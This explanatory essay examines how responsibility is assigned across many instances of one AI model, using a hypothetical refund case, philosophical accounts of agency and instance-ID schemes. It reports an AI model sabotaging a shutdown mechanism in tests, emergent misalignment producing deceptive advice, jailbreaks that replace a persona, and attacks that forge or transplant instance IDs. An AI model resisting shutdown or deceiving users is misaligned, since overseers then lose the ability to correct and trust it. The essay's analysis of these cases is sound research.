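# Attributing Actions and Responsibility Across Many Instances of One AI Model

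## The model, its instances and the people behind them

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots and automated office assistants, is a computer program that produces text piece by piece. A company can run the same model thousands of times at once, with each run handling its own conversation or task. When some of those runs do harm or make a discovery, the one responsible could be the single run, the model as a whole, the named character that customers deal with, a group of runs working together, or the company that built or deployed the system. Attributing actions and responsibility across many runs means choosing among these candidates and working out what the choice implies for blame, payment and credit. The subject draws on moral philosophy, law, safety engineering and the technical facts of how such models run.

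### One set of weights, thousands of runs

A *model* is a trained system defined by its weights, the numbers (billions of them, in current systems) set by training. To write, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle. Keshet (2026) explains in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the picking usually involves some chance, so identical inputs can produce different outputs. Nothing a customer types changes the weights, so one copy can serve many customers at the same time.

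Each of those runs is an *instance*, distinguished by its *context*, the text it is working from. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), a guide for engineers by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists standing instructions, message history, tool results and outside data as parts of the context. Two instances of one model have the same weights but differ in their contexts and in the random choices made as they generate text.

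A *hardware copy* of a model, meaning a copy of its weights loaded on a server, may serve many instances, and one instance may pass through several hardware copies. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how a provider may route successive turns of one conversation to different servers, the first in New York, the next in Texas, the third in California. A single processor may also work on many conversations at once. An instance's continuity comes from the conversation. Accordingly, the philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, associates what a user talks to with a "thread" of conversational memory. A thread is nearly the same as an instance, except that on Chalmers's view it continues even if the provider switches models partway through the conversation.

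Users see a chat window designed to look like a messaging app. The research group Rethink Priorities notes that this design encourages them to think of the system as they would a human correspondent. Users also see a *persona*, the character the model presents. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. A company that deploys the model can then add its own name and manner through its instructions to the model. Thousands of instances can share one persona, and one model can have different personas at different companies.

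A model by itself only produces text. To let it act, engineers add a *scaffold*, software that supplies tools, memory and a loop. For example, the model writes a request to look up an order, the scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's guide defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop", and *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) adds persistent memory, planning over several steps and self-correction to the definition. When the context grows too long, the scaffold may have the model summarise it and start again from the summary, which may leave out details that matter later.

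An instance can also start another instance, a *subagent*, to do part of its job. According to Anthropic, a subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. The lead instance then acts on a summary of material that was never in its own context. If the subagent misreads a company rule and the lead instance makes a promise based on the summary, each has done part of the same act.

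### Ava's refunds

In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs 10,000 instances of one model under the persona "Ava" to handle refunds. In one night, 200 of them each promise a $300 refund that company policy forbids, for a total loss of $60,000. The other 9,800 instances, with the same weights and the same name, make no such promise. The firm that trained the model is the *developer*, the retailer is the *deployer*, and the customers who make requests to Ava are the *users*.

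The retailer's staff would probably report the next morning that Ava had given away $60,000. It is not obvious what "Ava" refers to in that report. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) open *How to Count AIs* with a similar puzzle. A household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, the copies consult other companies' models, and the house ends up connected to a defence contractor's network. They ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen, which the facts of the story do not settle.

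Part of the trouble is that "who did it?" runs several questions together. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of "responsible": being a cause of an outcome, having a role or duty connected with it, being legally liable for it, and being morally responsible for it. They divide the moral sense again, into being the author of the outcome and being open to moral sanction for it. Their formula is "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", and for copies of one model the A is already in doubt. They remark in passing that a future version might include AI swarms, either as aggregates of systems or as single systems. Once the choice of actor becomes a question of its own, the refund case contains five:

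1. Which entity performed the act? One instance wrote each promise, but the same model wrote all 200, and every customer would say that Ava did.
2. What caused it? Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The weights, a vague line in the retailer's instructions and a customer's persistence could all pass that test for the same promise.
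3. Whose disposition does it show? The promises might reveal a tendency in the weights to placate people, a tendency that appears only under the Ava instructions, or nothing lasting at all.
4. Who deserves blame or credit? It could be an engineer who skipped a test, or a customer who lied. It could be nobody.
5. Who must answer or pay? The retailer may owe its customers an explanation, and perhaps the money, even if every employee behaved well.

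Who made a promise, who deserves blame for it and who owes money because of it are questions that need separate answers. An instance can make a promise without deserving blame for it, and a company can owe money for a promise that nobody on its staff wrote or read.

### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Blame ordinarily depends on control and knowledge. Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a person is responsible only if she knows the facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them. These conditions make responsibility easy to assign for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do and, through the manual, gives the operator control of it. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine runs as specified; otherwise, the manufacturer is.

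Matthias argued that learning machines undermine this arrangement. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which causes a considerable loss. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted or prevented this failure. A *responsibility gap* is a harm of this kind, for which no one seems to meet the usual conditions for responsibility. Matthias thought such cases would multiply because society was unlikely to give up the machines.

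The lift went on learning after delivery, but Ava's weights are fixed, so the developer and retailer can test the same model they will run. They still cannot predict its behaviour by inspecting the weights. As Matthias said of neural networks in general, one can only feed in test cases and observe the outputs. They therefore cannot predict what Ava will do in a single conversation, but they can largely predict how often it will behave in a given way over 10,000. If forbidden promises occur in 2% of conversations, a trial of 200 similar and independent conversations has about a 1.8% chance (0.98²⁰⁰) of showing none.

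That bears on the knowledge condition. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, holds that executives cannot excuse themselves by pleading ignorance of a subordinate's specific act if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, the retailer's managers could be responsible for the refunds even if they could not have predicted any one of them. They would have a better excuse if something new happened that night, such as customers spreading a trick that no reasonable test would have included.

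### Many hands

A gap opens when nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. The opposite problem, in which many people each contribute a little, has been familiar for longer. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called it the *problem of many hands*, because so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. In Ava's case, the contributors are the engineers who trained the model, the employee who wrote the refund instructions, whoever tested them, and the manager who approved the launch. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* adds that properties engineers have verified in each component may not hold when the components interact, so the whole can fail even if everyone's part passes inspection.

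Thompson thought that individuals, and not only the organisation, remain responsible when their acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He rejected the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it clears one person it clears each of the others in turn, and then no one is responsible. But he conceded in 2017 that the harm often exceeds the sum of the individual faults. He proposed that an organisation appoint independent, well-informed overseers in advance to find and repair faulty structures, so that there is someone to blame if they neglect that job.

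Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) challenges the responsibility gap more directly, arguing that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. Under what Kiener calls *strict moral answerability*, a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she was not at fault. The central example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. He drove carefully and deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to shrug and walk away. He owes the parents an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and an acknowledgement of his part in it.

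Kiener then extends the case to a self-driving vehicle. Carol's software speeds up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for clear road, and Dan has fitted tyres that grip poorly on wet surfaces. Neither fault alone would have caused the crash, but Carol and Dan must both answer for it. The size of a contribution may affect how strong the duty to answer is, or whom the victims should approach first, but not whether the duty exists. On this view, the developer, the retailer and the individuals involved must each answer for the refunds if they helped to cause them and had an obligation to guard against them.

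Kiener's argument is a good reply to anyone who fears that victims will have nobody to turn to for an explanation. It is a weaker reply to Matthias, because it changes the kind of responsibility at issue from blame to answerability, and a person can owe an explanation for something that was nobody's fault. Kiener presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive proof. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that AI created or worsened them, since human practices of blame were already badly flawed.

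### Whether the system itself can be blameworthy

These arguments are all attempts to find a responsible human. The gap would be smaller if the AI system itself could be to blame, but philosophers disagree about whether it can be. Porter and colleagues report the prevailing view that AI systems are not moral agents. They argue that this is because such systems cannot choose to act otherwise. Keshet argues that a morally responsible agent must be able to take on commitments and treat its actions as its own, which requires that its thoughts mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer reading "22°C" is about the temperature only because people read it that way. Keshet holds that a language model's output is about things only in the same way, and that picking tokens partly by chance makes the output less predictable but does not make the model its author. On this view, responsibility stays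 with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, defend the opposite conclusion for one kind of blame, which philosophers call attributability. To blame an agent in this sense is to judge it negatively on the basis of its conduct, and to disapprove. If Babila steps on your foot to hurt you, you can infer that she is cruel, whereas you learn nothing about Abegail if she does it because somebody pushed her. This kind of blame requires only that the conduct express a lack of good will, and they argue that the conduct of some AI systems can do so. They do not infer that the systems deserve punishment or owe anyone an explanation.

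The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Keshet denies that AI systems have a demanding status that includes answering for one's acts, while Altehenger and colleagues assert that they have a more modest one that does not. They still disagree about whether a good or bad will requires only a state that works like a desire, steering behaviour towards some things rather than others, or whether that state must also mean something to the system. Beckmann and Butlin cite a growing body of work that finds states resembling beliefs, desires and intentions in language models. This work strengthens the case that models have states that work like desires, but it does not show that those states mean anything to the models.

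Either verdict leaves open the question of which entity acted. Even if the promises do express a lack of concern for the retailer's rules, the critic still has to say which entity lacks that concern. A judgement on the 200 instances doesn't apply to the other 9,800, while a judgement on the model applies to all 10,000 and to every instance of it that other companies run under other names.

If only people can be responsible, the retailer still has to find out which people, and that depends on what the 200 instances had in common. A flaw in the weights points to the developer, a badly drafted instruction to the retailer's own staff, and a deceptive message to the customer who sent it. Arbel and colleagues call the link from an AI's action to the human or company behind it *thin identity*. They use *thick identity* for the division of AI entities into lasting agents with coherent goals of their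 own, which they think the law will need in order to penalize AI systems directly. Their case for such penalties is practical and does not depend on the systems being conscious. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise recommends that outsiders and the state be able to hold accountable either the AI or somebody connected with it, such as an owner if one can be traced. Holding either one accountable requires a way to tell one AI from another, because penalizing the wrong instance or billing the wrong company does nothing to discourage whatever caused the loss.

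## Which entity acts: instance, model, persona or a group with shared goals

Each of the 200 customers in the refund case has a written promise such as "I can refund you $300", but the word "I" does not show who made the promise. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) raises the same problem about the word "it" in talk about AI systems. A model runs as many replicas, engineers restore it from saved copies, and servers rebuild its context on new hardware, so "it" could refer to several things. People hear fluent first-person talk and assume there is a speaker before anyone has identified one. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several candidates for the agent. Depending on the candidate, 200 agents broke the retailer's policy, or one did, or the number is unknown until someone finds out what the instances were trying to achieve.

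### The conversation as the agent

Chalmers tries to identify what a customer is dealing with. He calls it a quasi-agent, meaning that people can interpret its behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, and he leaves open whether it really has any. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. That decision matters more for blame than for authorship. The retailer can work out which quasi-agent wrote a promise without knowing whether it believed anything, but a critic who disapproves of the quasi-agent's attitude to the rules assumes it has one.

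Beckmann and Butlin list five conditions that Chalmers sets for the candidate. It must actually process the messages and produce the replies, persist through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires, have the beliefs and desires it appears to have, and form a single unified system. The model, understood as the abstract function its weights define, meets these conditions poorly. It would exist as a mathematical object even if nobody ran it, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one set of beliefs and desires. A hardware copy meets the conditions no better, because conversations and hardware copies do not correspond one to one.

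An instance comes closer to meeting the conditions, although no single machine corresponds to it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts Chalmers's reply to that worry, which is that an instance is virtual in the same way as an Amazon shopping cart. The cart runs on machines around the world, but it is still real, since the customer can put things in it and find them there later. Chalmers also draws a parallel with *Severance*, a television series about office workers who have one set of memories at work and another at home.

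He settles on the thread instead of the instance so that the agent survives a change of model, as when a service switches from a quick model to a slower reasoning model. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the agent does not survive such a change, because of how a model carries information forward. For each token, a model computes and stores intermediate results that it can retrieve when it processes later tokens. When Llama 3 70B predicts a token that follows 100 others, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to these stored results (eight attention heads in each of 80 layers, for each earlier position), and each link carries 128 numbers.

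Some of the stored results work like plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found a representation of "rabbit" active before the model had begun the new line. A different model that took over after the words "His hunger" would receive the words but not the plan. It would have to recompute everything with its own weights, and might end the line with "habit". Moving the same model to another server is less disruptive, because the same weights applied to the same text produce nearly the same internal states.

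Suppose a quick model handles a customer's complaint, then a reasoning model takes over and writes a promise to the customer. On Chalmers's view, the same agent heard the complaint and made the promise, while on Beckmann and Butlin's view, a second agent inherited the transcript and made the promise. The customer has reason to prefer Chalmers's view because it holds the agent that heard the complaint to the promise. An engineer looking for the fault has reason to prefer Beckmann and Butlin's view because the reasoning model generated the promise afresh from the transcript.

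Apart from such switches, both versions imply the same thing about the refunds: 200 agents made one promise each, and the other 9,800 had no part in it. Under either version, the 200 could have broken the same rule on the same night without it being a coincidence, because separate agents can act from a common cause, just as 200 employees can all follow the same bad memo.

Blame is harder to fit into this account. The kind of blame Altehenger, Menges and Schulte describe targets what an agent's conduct expresses, and an instance has little of its own to express. It shares its weights with the other 9,800 instances, and the retailer and the customer supplied much of its context. An instance could be the author of a promise while the attitude behind it, if there is one, belongs to something larger.

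### The model behind the instances

The weights are the obvious place to look for that attitude, since they explain what the instances have in common. Changing them can have wide effects. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one narrow task changes its behaviour in unrelated conversations. In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave deceptive advice and expressed hostility to humans when it answered unrelated questions, while versions trained on secure code did not. Wide effects can also be useful. If the developer retrains Ava's model to stop making forbidden promises, every later instance changes, whereas correcting one instance leaves the rest as they were.

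But weights do nothing until someone runs them on a context. A copy stored on a disk has the same tendencies as the one the retailer is running, but it has made no promises to anyone. A whole model's behaviour can also be incoherent. Goldstein and Lederman, whom Beckmann and Butlin cite, agree with Chalmers that attributing beliefs and desires to a whole model does not predict its behaviour well. For example, Ava's model kept to the policy in 9,800 conversations and broke it in 200, possibly doing both at the same moment.

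Someone who holds that the model is the agent can answer that people also behave differently under different pressures. A tendency to give in whenever a customer mentions a bereavement would be stable, and it would explain both the 200 promises and the 9,800 conversations without a promise. This is a good answer for showing that the model has a tendency, but it doesn't show that the model, rather than one of its instances, made any particular promise. Anyone who still holds that the model is the agent must say that one agent made all 200 promises.

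It is also unclear what counts as one model. If the retailer trains the developer's model further on old refund conversations, the weights change slightly. The result is a new model if we identify models by their exact weights, but the same model if we identify them by the original, much longer round of training on text. Anthropic tries to give Claude good values, and Arbel and colleagues ask, "which Claude?" It could be the base model, each version that somebody has trained further, or each conversation. They find the same gap in SB 53, a California law that requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade human control. The law does not specify how to attribute an evasion when the system consists of millions of instances.

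### The persona as a real pattern or a projection

The retailer's customers would say that Ava promised, but the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks such talk rests on an illusion. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes him as saying that every step in a conversation is a separate processing event, and that only the transcript connects them. He imagines a doctor who tells a patient that she will have "the same doctor" at every appointment, because each new doctor will receive a full transcript of the previous visits. The patient would rightly object. On Birch's view, the customers project a lasting character onto a series of events, and there is no Ava who could have promised anything.

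The essay replies that the comparison is unfair. A second doctor reads the notes with a different brain and a different life history, whereas the next server applies the same weights to all the text the model has received in that conversation. In a fair comparison, the second doctor would have the first one's brain, in the same state and with the same history, and it would no longer be obvious that the patient had a new doctor. Keeling and Street (2026) make a similar reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, but they admit that it covers only conversations that one model handles throughout.

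Keeling and Street mainly argue that the character is in the conversation, not inside a model, as Birch assumes. His assumption implies that several models could not sustain one character. Keeling and Street take their test of whether the character is real from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this test, a pattern is real if someone can describe it more briefly than by listing every physical detail and can still use the description to predict what happens. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a "glider" is a shape that moves across the grid. It consists only of cells, but anyone who recognises it can predict where it will be next without calculating every cell.

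Keeling and Street try the test on a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her desire for order at court, which he could not do efficiently from the state of Roberta's brain. Even so, Keeling and Street deny that the queen has a mind, because Roberta's and Callum's minds explain everything that happens in the game, as well as what happens when one of them breaks character.

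Keeling and Street think that no language model stands behind Ava as Roberta stands behind the queen, which would make Ava only a part that something else was playing. They point out that several models may contribute to one character, and they cite evidence from Marks and colleagues that trained models produce text that makes no psychological sense outside their usual dialogues. Unlike Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, Ava is also not only in the user's head. Two customers who disagree about whether Ava will refuse a request can ask and find out, whereas two castaways who made separate predictions about Wilson would have no reason to agree, because the ball never does anything to correct them.

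The weakest step in Keeling and Street's argument is the one that excludes an actor, since they call the evidence for it early. They also assume Dennett's account of mental states without defending it, and they present their conclusion as plausible, not proven. But the retailer can reject Birch's verdict on the refunds without a theory of mental states, because a character whose behaviour different people can predict and test is more than a projection.

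Keeling and Street's account implies that there are 10,000 Avas rather than one, and that 200 of them made forbidden promises. They hold that a character exists only when an actual conversation brings it out, and that one merely latent in the weights is a potential character. A character persists because its later states build on its earlier ones, as when a user scolds it for condescension and it apologises profusely the next time it slips. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that passes from man to man while the character continues. Ava's states in one customer's conversation do not build on those in another's, so each conversation has a separate Ava.

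The total could be even higher. A user can "jailbreak" a model by writing a message that gets it to abandon its rules. Keeling and Street suggest that a sudden change of this kind may replace one character with another, whereas a gradual drift in character would not. If a customer's jailbreak worked instantly, then perhaps a character other than Ava promised the $300.

Treating Ava as a single agent requires a different theory. On what Beckmann and Butlin call the *model-persona view*, the agent is the set of mechanisms in a running model that shape its behaviour whenever a particular persona is active. This agent can be present on many servers at once. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with the television series *Pantheon*, in which captors run many copies of an uploaded engineer in parallel. Each copy has his skills and temperament and is unaware of the others, but a viewer can recognise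 them all as him.

The main objection is that nothing passes between the copies. One customer might persuade Ava that the refund policy changed this morning while another persuades her that it did not, and neither conversation would affect the other. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the two beliefs would reflect different experiences, much as a person's beliefs do at different times. This explains why the beliefs differ, but not why a single believer would hold both. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) holds that two systems may have the same self, meaning the same functional organisation, and still be separate subjects. That paper is about welfare, but the point also applies to action. Even if two Avas have the same character, it doesn't follow that one did what the other did.

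Even if there is a single agent, it may not be Ava. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a persona, which affects how a model responds across almost all contexts, from a role, which is added on top of a persona. When the helpful assistant plays Voldemort, it still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character does not. A retailer that adds a name and a friendly manner has probably created only a role. If so, the agent on the model-persona view is the developer's Assistant, which uses the name Ava for this job and other names elsewhere. Keeling and Street similarly concede that an instruction as bare as "You are a pirate" may create a character too thin to explain anything.

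An investigator might be able to check which persona was active when an instance made its promise. Beckmann and Butlin had the model Qwen 3 32B process a conversation in which it came to present itself as conscious. They then shifted the stored states of its earlier replies towards the assistant persona, without changing the text. When they asked it ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited one always called itself a "language model". This was a small experiment on one model, and nobody has shown that the same measurement can identify the active persona in real incidents.

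### A group with shared goals

Arbel and colleagues start from the law's purposes. Thin identity, the link between an AI and a human or company, lets the law hold people accountable, and they compare it to the rules requiring banks to identify their customers. This link can be hard to establish because people who use AI have a reason to make its actions hard to trace, even if they have done nothing malicious. Starting a new instance is also far easier than stealing a person's identity. In their story about the household network, the logs contain a "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" that nobody claims. The link is easier to establish in the refund case because all 10,000 instances were working for the retailer.

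Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough. They imagine a legal system in which Wal-Mart, but not the employee, could be liable for an employee's killing spree. The employee, who knew the plan and could most easily have prevented it, would have no legal reason to stop. AI agents likewise make many decisions that no human reviews. For penalties to influence those decisions directly, the law also needs thick identity, which Arbel and colleagues define by behaviour. A collection of instances counts as one agent if it acts as though it were rationally pursuing a common set of goals, whatever hardware or weights it uses.

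Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. In one version, Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, so punishing Anna has no effect on Betty's behaviour. The law must treat the twins as two agents and find out which one acted. In the other version, both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will happily confess to what Betty did, or hand Betty her savings before a court can seize them. Even if the court identifies the guilty twin, punishing only her achieves nothing, because her sister goes on pursuing what they both want, so the court has to treat them as one agent and penalize both.

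The twins look alike in both versions, but the versions differ in whether each twin cares about the other's success. Two instances could have identically worded goals and still be rivals, as when each aims to get its own customer served first. Arbel and colleagues call a goal indexical if it counts as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. For example, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. If each instance of Ava aims to satisfy its own customer and is indifferent to the others, the refund case has 200 agents at fault. If every instance aims for Ava's customers to be satisfied, no matter which instance satisfies them, all 10,000 may be one agent, including the 9,800 that promised nothing.

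The account therefore has no verdict on the refunds until somebody discovers what the instances' goals are. Arbel and colleagues list six obstacles to finding out:

- Swarms: an instance may start many copies of itself, and it is hard to tell whether they have one set of beliefs and desires or several.
- Teams that cross models: instances of models from different companies can work together so closely that the maker's name is a poor guide to who shares whose goals.
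- Gradual replacement: an agent may receive new weights, then new instructions, then a new context, like the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced every plank. At some point it may have become a different agent.
- Rapid creation and deletion: one instance lasts just long enough to test a router and another works for years, which makes it difficult to find a general rule for both.
- Copying: someone who copies an agent can copy the weights alone, or the instructions and the conversation too. Afterwards there may be no answer to which copy is the original.
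- Limits on observation: observers have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, but two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

The retailer could encounter most of these in one night. It might change the refund instructions at midnight, while an instance of Ava consults subagents that use another company's model and stop running after a few seconds.

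The limit on observation is the most serious because it threatens to make the method circular. To infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, an investigator must know which behaviour is its own, and on this account that depends on its goals. Experiments offer a way to avoid this circularity. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown resisted more when they were told that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the prompt introduced both the lack of other copies and the permanence of the shutdown, and either could have produced the effect. A test that varied only whether other copies would continue would give better evidence of such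 concern.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the A-corp, whose incentives would sort AI systems into groups with common goals. They do not expect courts to work out AI agents' goals case by case. Without something like the A-corp, the goal-based account explains why finding the right unit matters but gives the retailer little help in finding it.

### Letting the purpose decide

Biologists face a similar difficulty with Pando, a stand of quaking aspen in Utah whose trunks, about 47,000 of them, are genetically identical and grow from one root system. A logger would count trunks, since cutting one down leaves the others standing. Someone studying how water moves through the roots would count one organism. A geneticist might also include a cutting planted in another state. All three could agree on every fact about the trees and still count differently.

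Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, take a comparable approach to AI. They complain that writers on these systems presuppose an answer to the question of identity without a framework for counting, and they propose four levels of analysis, based partly on an analogy with software. Beckmann and Butlin also allow that no single solution may be correct. In the refund case, this pluralism would let the retailer name an instance when asking who wrote a promise, and the model when asking what tendency the promise reveals. The group with shared goals would matter only if someone wanted to change the agents' behaviour by penalizing them.

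Pluralism is most useful when the purpose is definite. Suppose the retailer decides to have a second AI approve every refund before telling the customer, and asks whether another instance of the same model counts as a different AI. If the danger is that customers lie persuasively, a new instance that sees only the order and the policy is different enough, because the lies are not in its context. If the danger is a flaw in the weights, the new instance probably has the same flaw, so the retailer needs another model. A version made by training the same original model further may not be different enough.

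Other connections matter if the retailer is worried that the two will cooperate against it. They might read and write to the same store of notes, which would let them share plans. Or a developer might have trained them on tasks that rewarded both for a joint result, in which case they may have learned to pursue a common aim. The question "Is it the same AI?" has no useful answer until the retailer says which danger it is worried about.

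Choosing the unit becomes a problem when the people who choose it have a stake in the result. Suppose the developer has agreed to compensate the retailer for losses caused by faulty agents, up to $10,000 per agent. If each of the 200 instances is an agent, each has caused a loss of $300, so the limit never applies and the developer owes the full $60,000. If the model is the agent, the developer owes $10,000. If the contract instead had no upper limit but excluded losses below $500 per agent, the developer would owe nothing when counting by instance and $60,000 when counting by model. The developer would therefore argue for one agent under the first contract and 200 under the second, and it could cite respected philosophers in support of either count.

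The parties can also shift blame by attributing the action to a unit for which someone else, or nobody, has to answer. The developer may say that the model was sound and the retailer's persona, Ava, was at fault, while the retailer may say that Ava is only a name and the fault was in the model. Both may add that a customer's jailbreak had replaced Ava with another character, which no longer exists.

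Pluralism needs a rule against this, and the natural one is to choose the unit according to the purpose of the attribution, before anyone knows whom the choice will favour. If the $10,000 limit exists to cap the developer's loss from any one defect, and the defect is in the weights, then the model is the right unit and the developer owes $10,000. If the $500 threshold exists to keep out trivial claims, it should not exclude one retailer's loss of $60,000, so the 200 promises should again be counted together, and this time the developer pays in full. The same rule applies to praise, so a retailer that advertises the million cases "Ava" has resolved cannot then say that each bad refund came from a separate agent.

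## Tracing an outcome to one instance

To establish who wrote a particular promise, the retailer has to identify the instance. It must trace a $300 credit on a customer's account to one run among 10,000, so it needs a record that connects the promise to the run that sent it. If that run relied on subagents, somebody must also work out which of them went wrong.

### Identifiers for instances

All 10,000 instances share the name Ava and the same model version, so neither identifies a particular instance. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose in *IDs for AI Systems* that each instance have its own ID. The ID consists of an identifier, a string of characters that refers to only one instance, and attributes, which can be any information useful to someone dealing with that instance. They suggest making the identifier from a part shared by every instance of a system and a part unique to the run.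 A refund promise might then carry the label "ava-refunds:004871".

The attributes can include earlier incidents involving the instance, test results for the system it belongs to, its standing instructions, and its relations to other instances. The relations matter most for tracing. An ID can list an instance's ancestors (the instances that started it) and its descendants (the instances it started). In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts several subagents to make them, perhaps through different AI companies. The telephone company records each subagent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police follow the ancestor links to the first agent and from there to the user.

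Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police in this scenario could probably find the user through internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. Other existing tools have narrower uses. Online services issue access tokens to the programs that log in to them, but Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a token works for one service at a time. It cannot connect what an agent did on a booking site with what the same agent did at a bank, or connect a subagent with the instance that started it.

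The proposal is modeled on aircraft tail numbers. A tail number identifies one aircraft, and a regulator can use it to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history, as well as records that cover other aircraft of the same type. Similarly, the ID of instance 4871 could link to a complaint about that instance's conversation and to test results that hold for all 10,000 instances.

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a conversation can be copied, so the proposal needs extra rules. If a user regenerates a reply and continues from both versions, the conversation splits into two branches, and each needs its own ID with a link to their common ancestor. A saved conversation keeps its ID when the user reopens it. If software combines two instances, the result gets a new ID with links to both. Further training changes the part of the ID that refers to the system.

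### Why a hash of the weights is not enough

A developer could instead identify a model by a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the weights. Identical weights always give the same hash, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes the hash.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) defines an identifier as an attribute for which every agent has a value and no two agents have the same value. If at least two agents share a value, the attribute is only a partial identifier. A hash of the weights is a partial identifier because agents from the same release have the same hash, so it does not identify an instance.

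Ava's hash would rule out every other model, but it would match all 10,000 of the retailer's instances and any that other companies run. Even slight further training would also change the hash. Partial identifiers can still identify an instance when combined. The hash, the version of the instructions, the order number and the minute of the promise may together match only one run, so a retailer with good logs might find the instance without a formal ID.

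Ramil and colleagues propose a cryptographic solution. Each agent signs its actions with a private key, and anyone can check the signature against the agent's matching public identifier. Copying the model's weights does not give someone the key. The scheme also includes a signed statement of who owns the agent and what it may do, and a record of its behaviour, such as how quickly it responds and how often it refuses. A sudden change in that record could reveal that the owner has secretly substituted another model.

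The behavioural record is better for distinguishing models than instances, since two instances with the same weights and instructions tend to behave alike. Because instances share the same weights, a signing key unique to one instance has to be stored in the scaffold or somewhere else outside the model. Anyone who copies the scaffold and its key can run a second instance that signs in the same way. A valid signature therefore proves that the signer had the key, but it identifies one instance only as long as no other instance has that key.

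### How identifiers fail

Chan and colleagues distinguish three attacks on instance IDs: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging an ID that seems to come from a trusted company, and attaching somebody else's genuine ID to one's own instance. Encryption and digital signatures help against the first two. Preventing the third requires linking the ID to each piece of output, so that nobody can move the ID from one message to another. If that link fails, investigators may accuse an innocent user, who may lack the expertise to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore think that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. A user might also lend an ID willingly, or use one to obtain something for somebody else, as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager.

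Often there may be no ID that links an outcome to an instance. People who run a model on their own computers have no deployer to issue one. A user can paste an old conversation into a new instance, which removes the link to the original instance. A customer can also build a product that combines the replies of two instances, and the company running those instances would not know that this third system existed.

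A subagent may also be gone before anyone traces its mistake. Ramil and colleagues observe that people can copy and retire agents at machine speed. If a subagent misread the refund policy and then stopped, the ID on the promise would lead to the instance that sent it, but only the subagent's summary would remain unless somebody had kept its context. How long to keep such records depends partly on storage. Chan and colleagues compare keeping them to the requirement that banks keep records for fixed periods.

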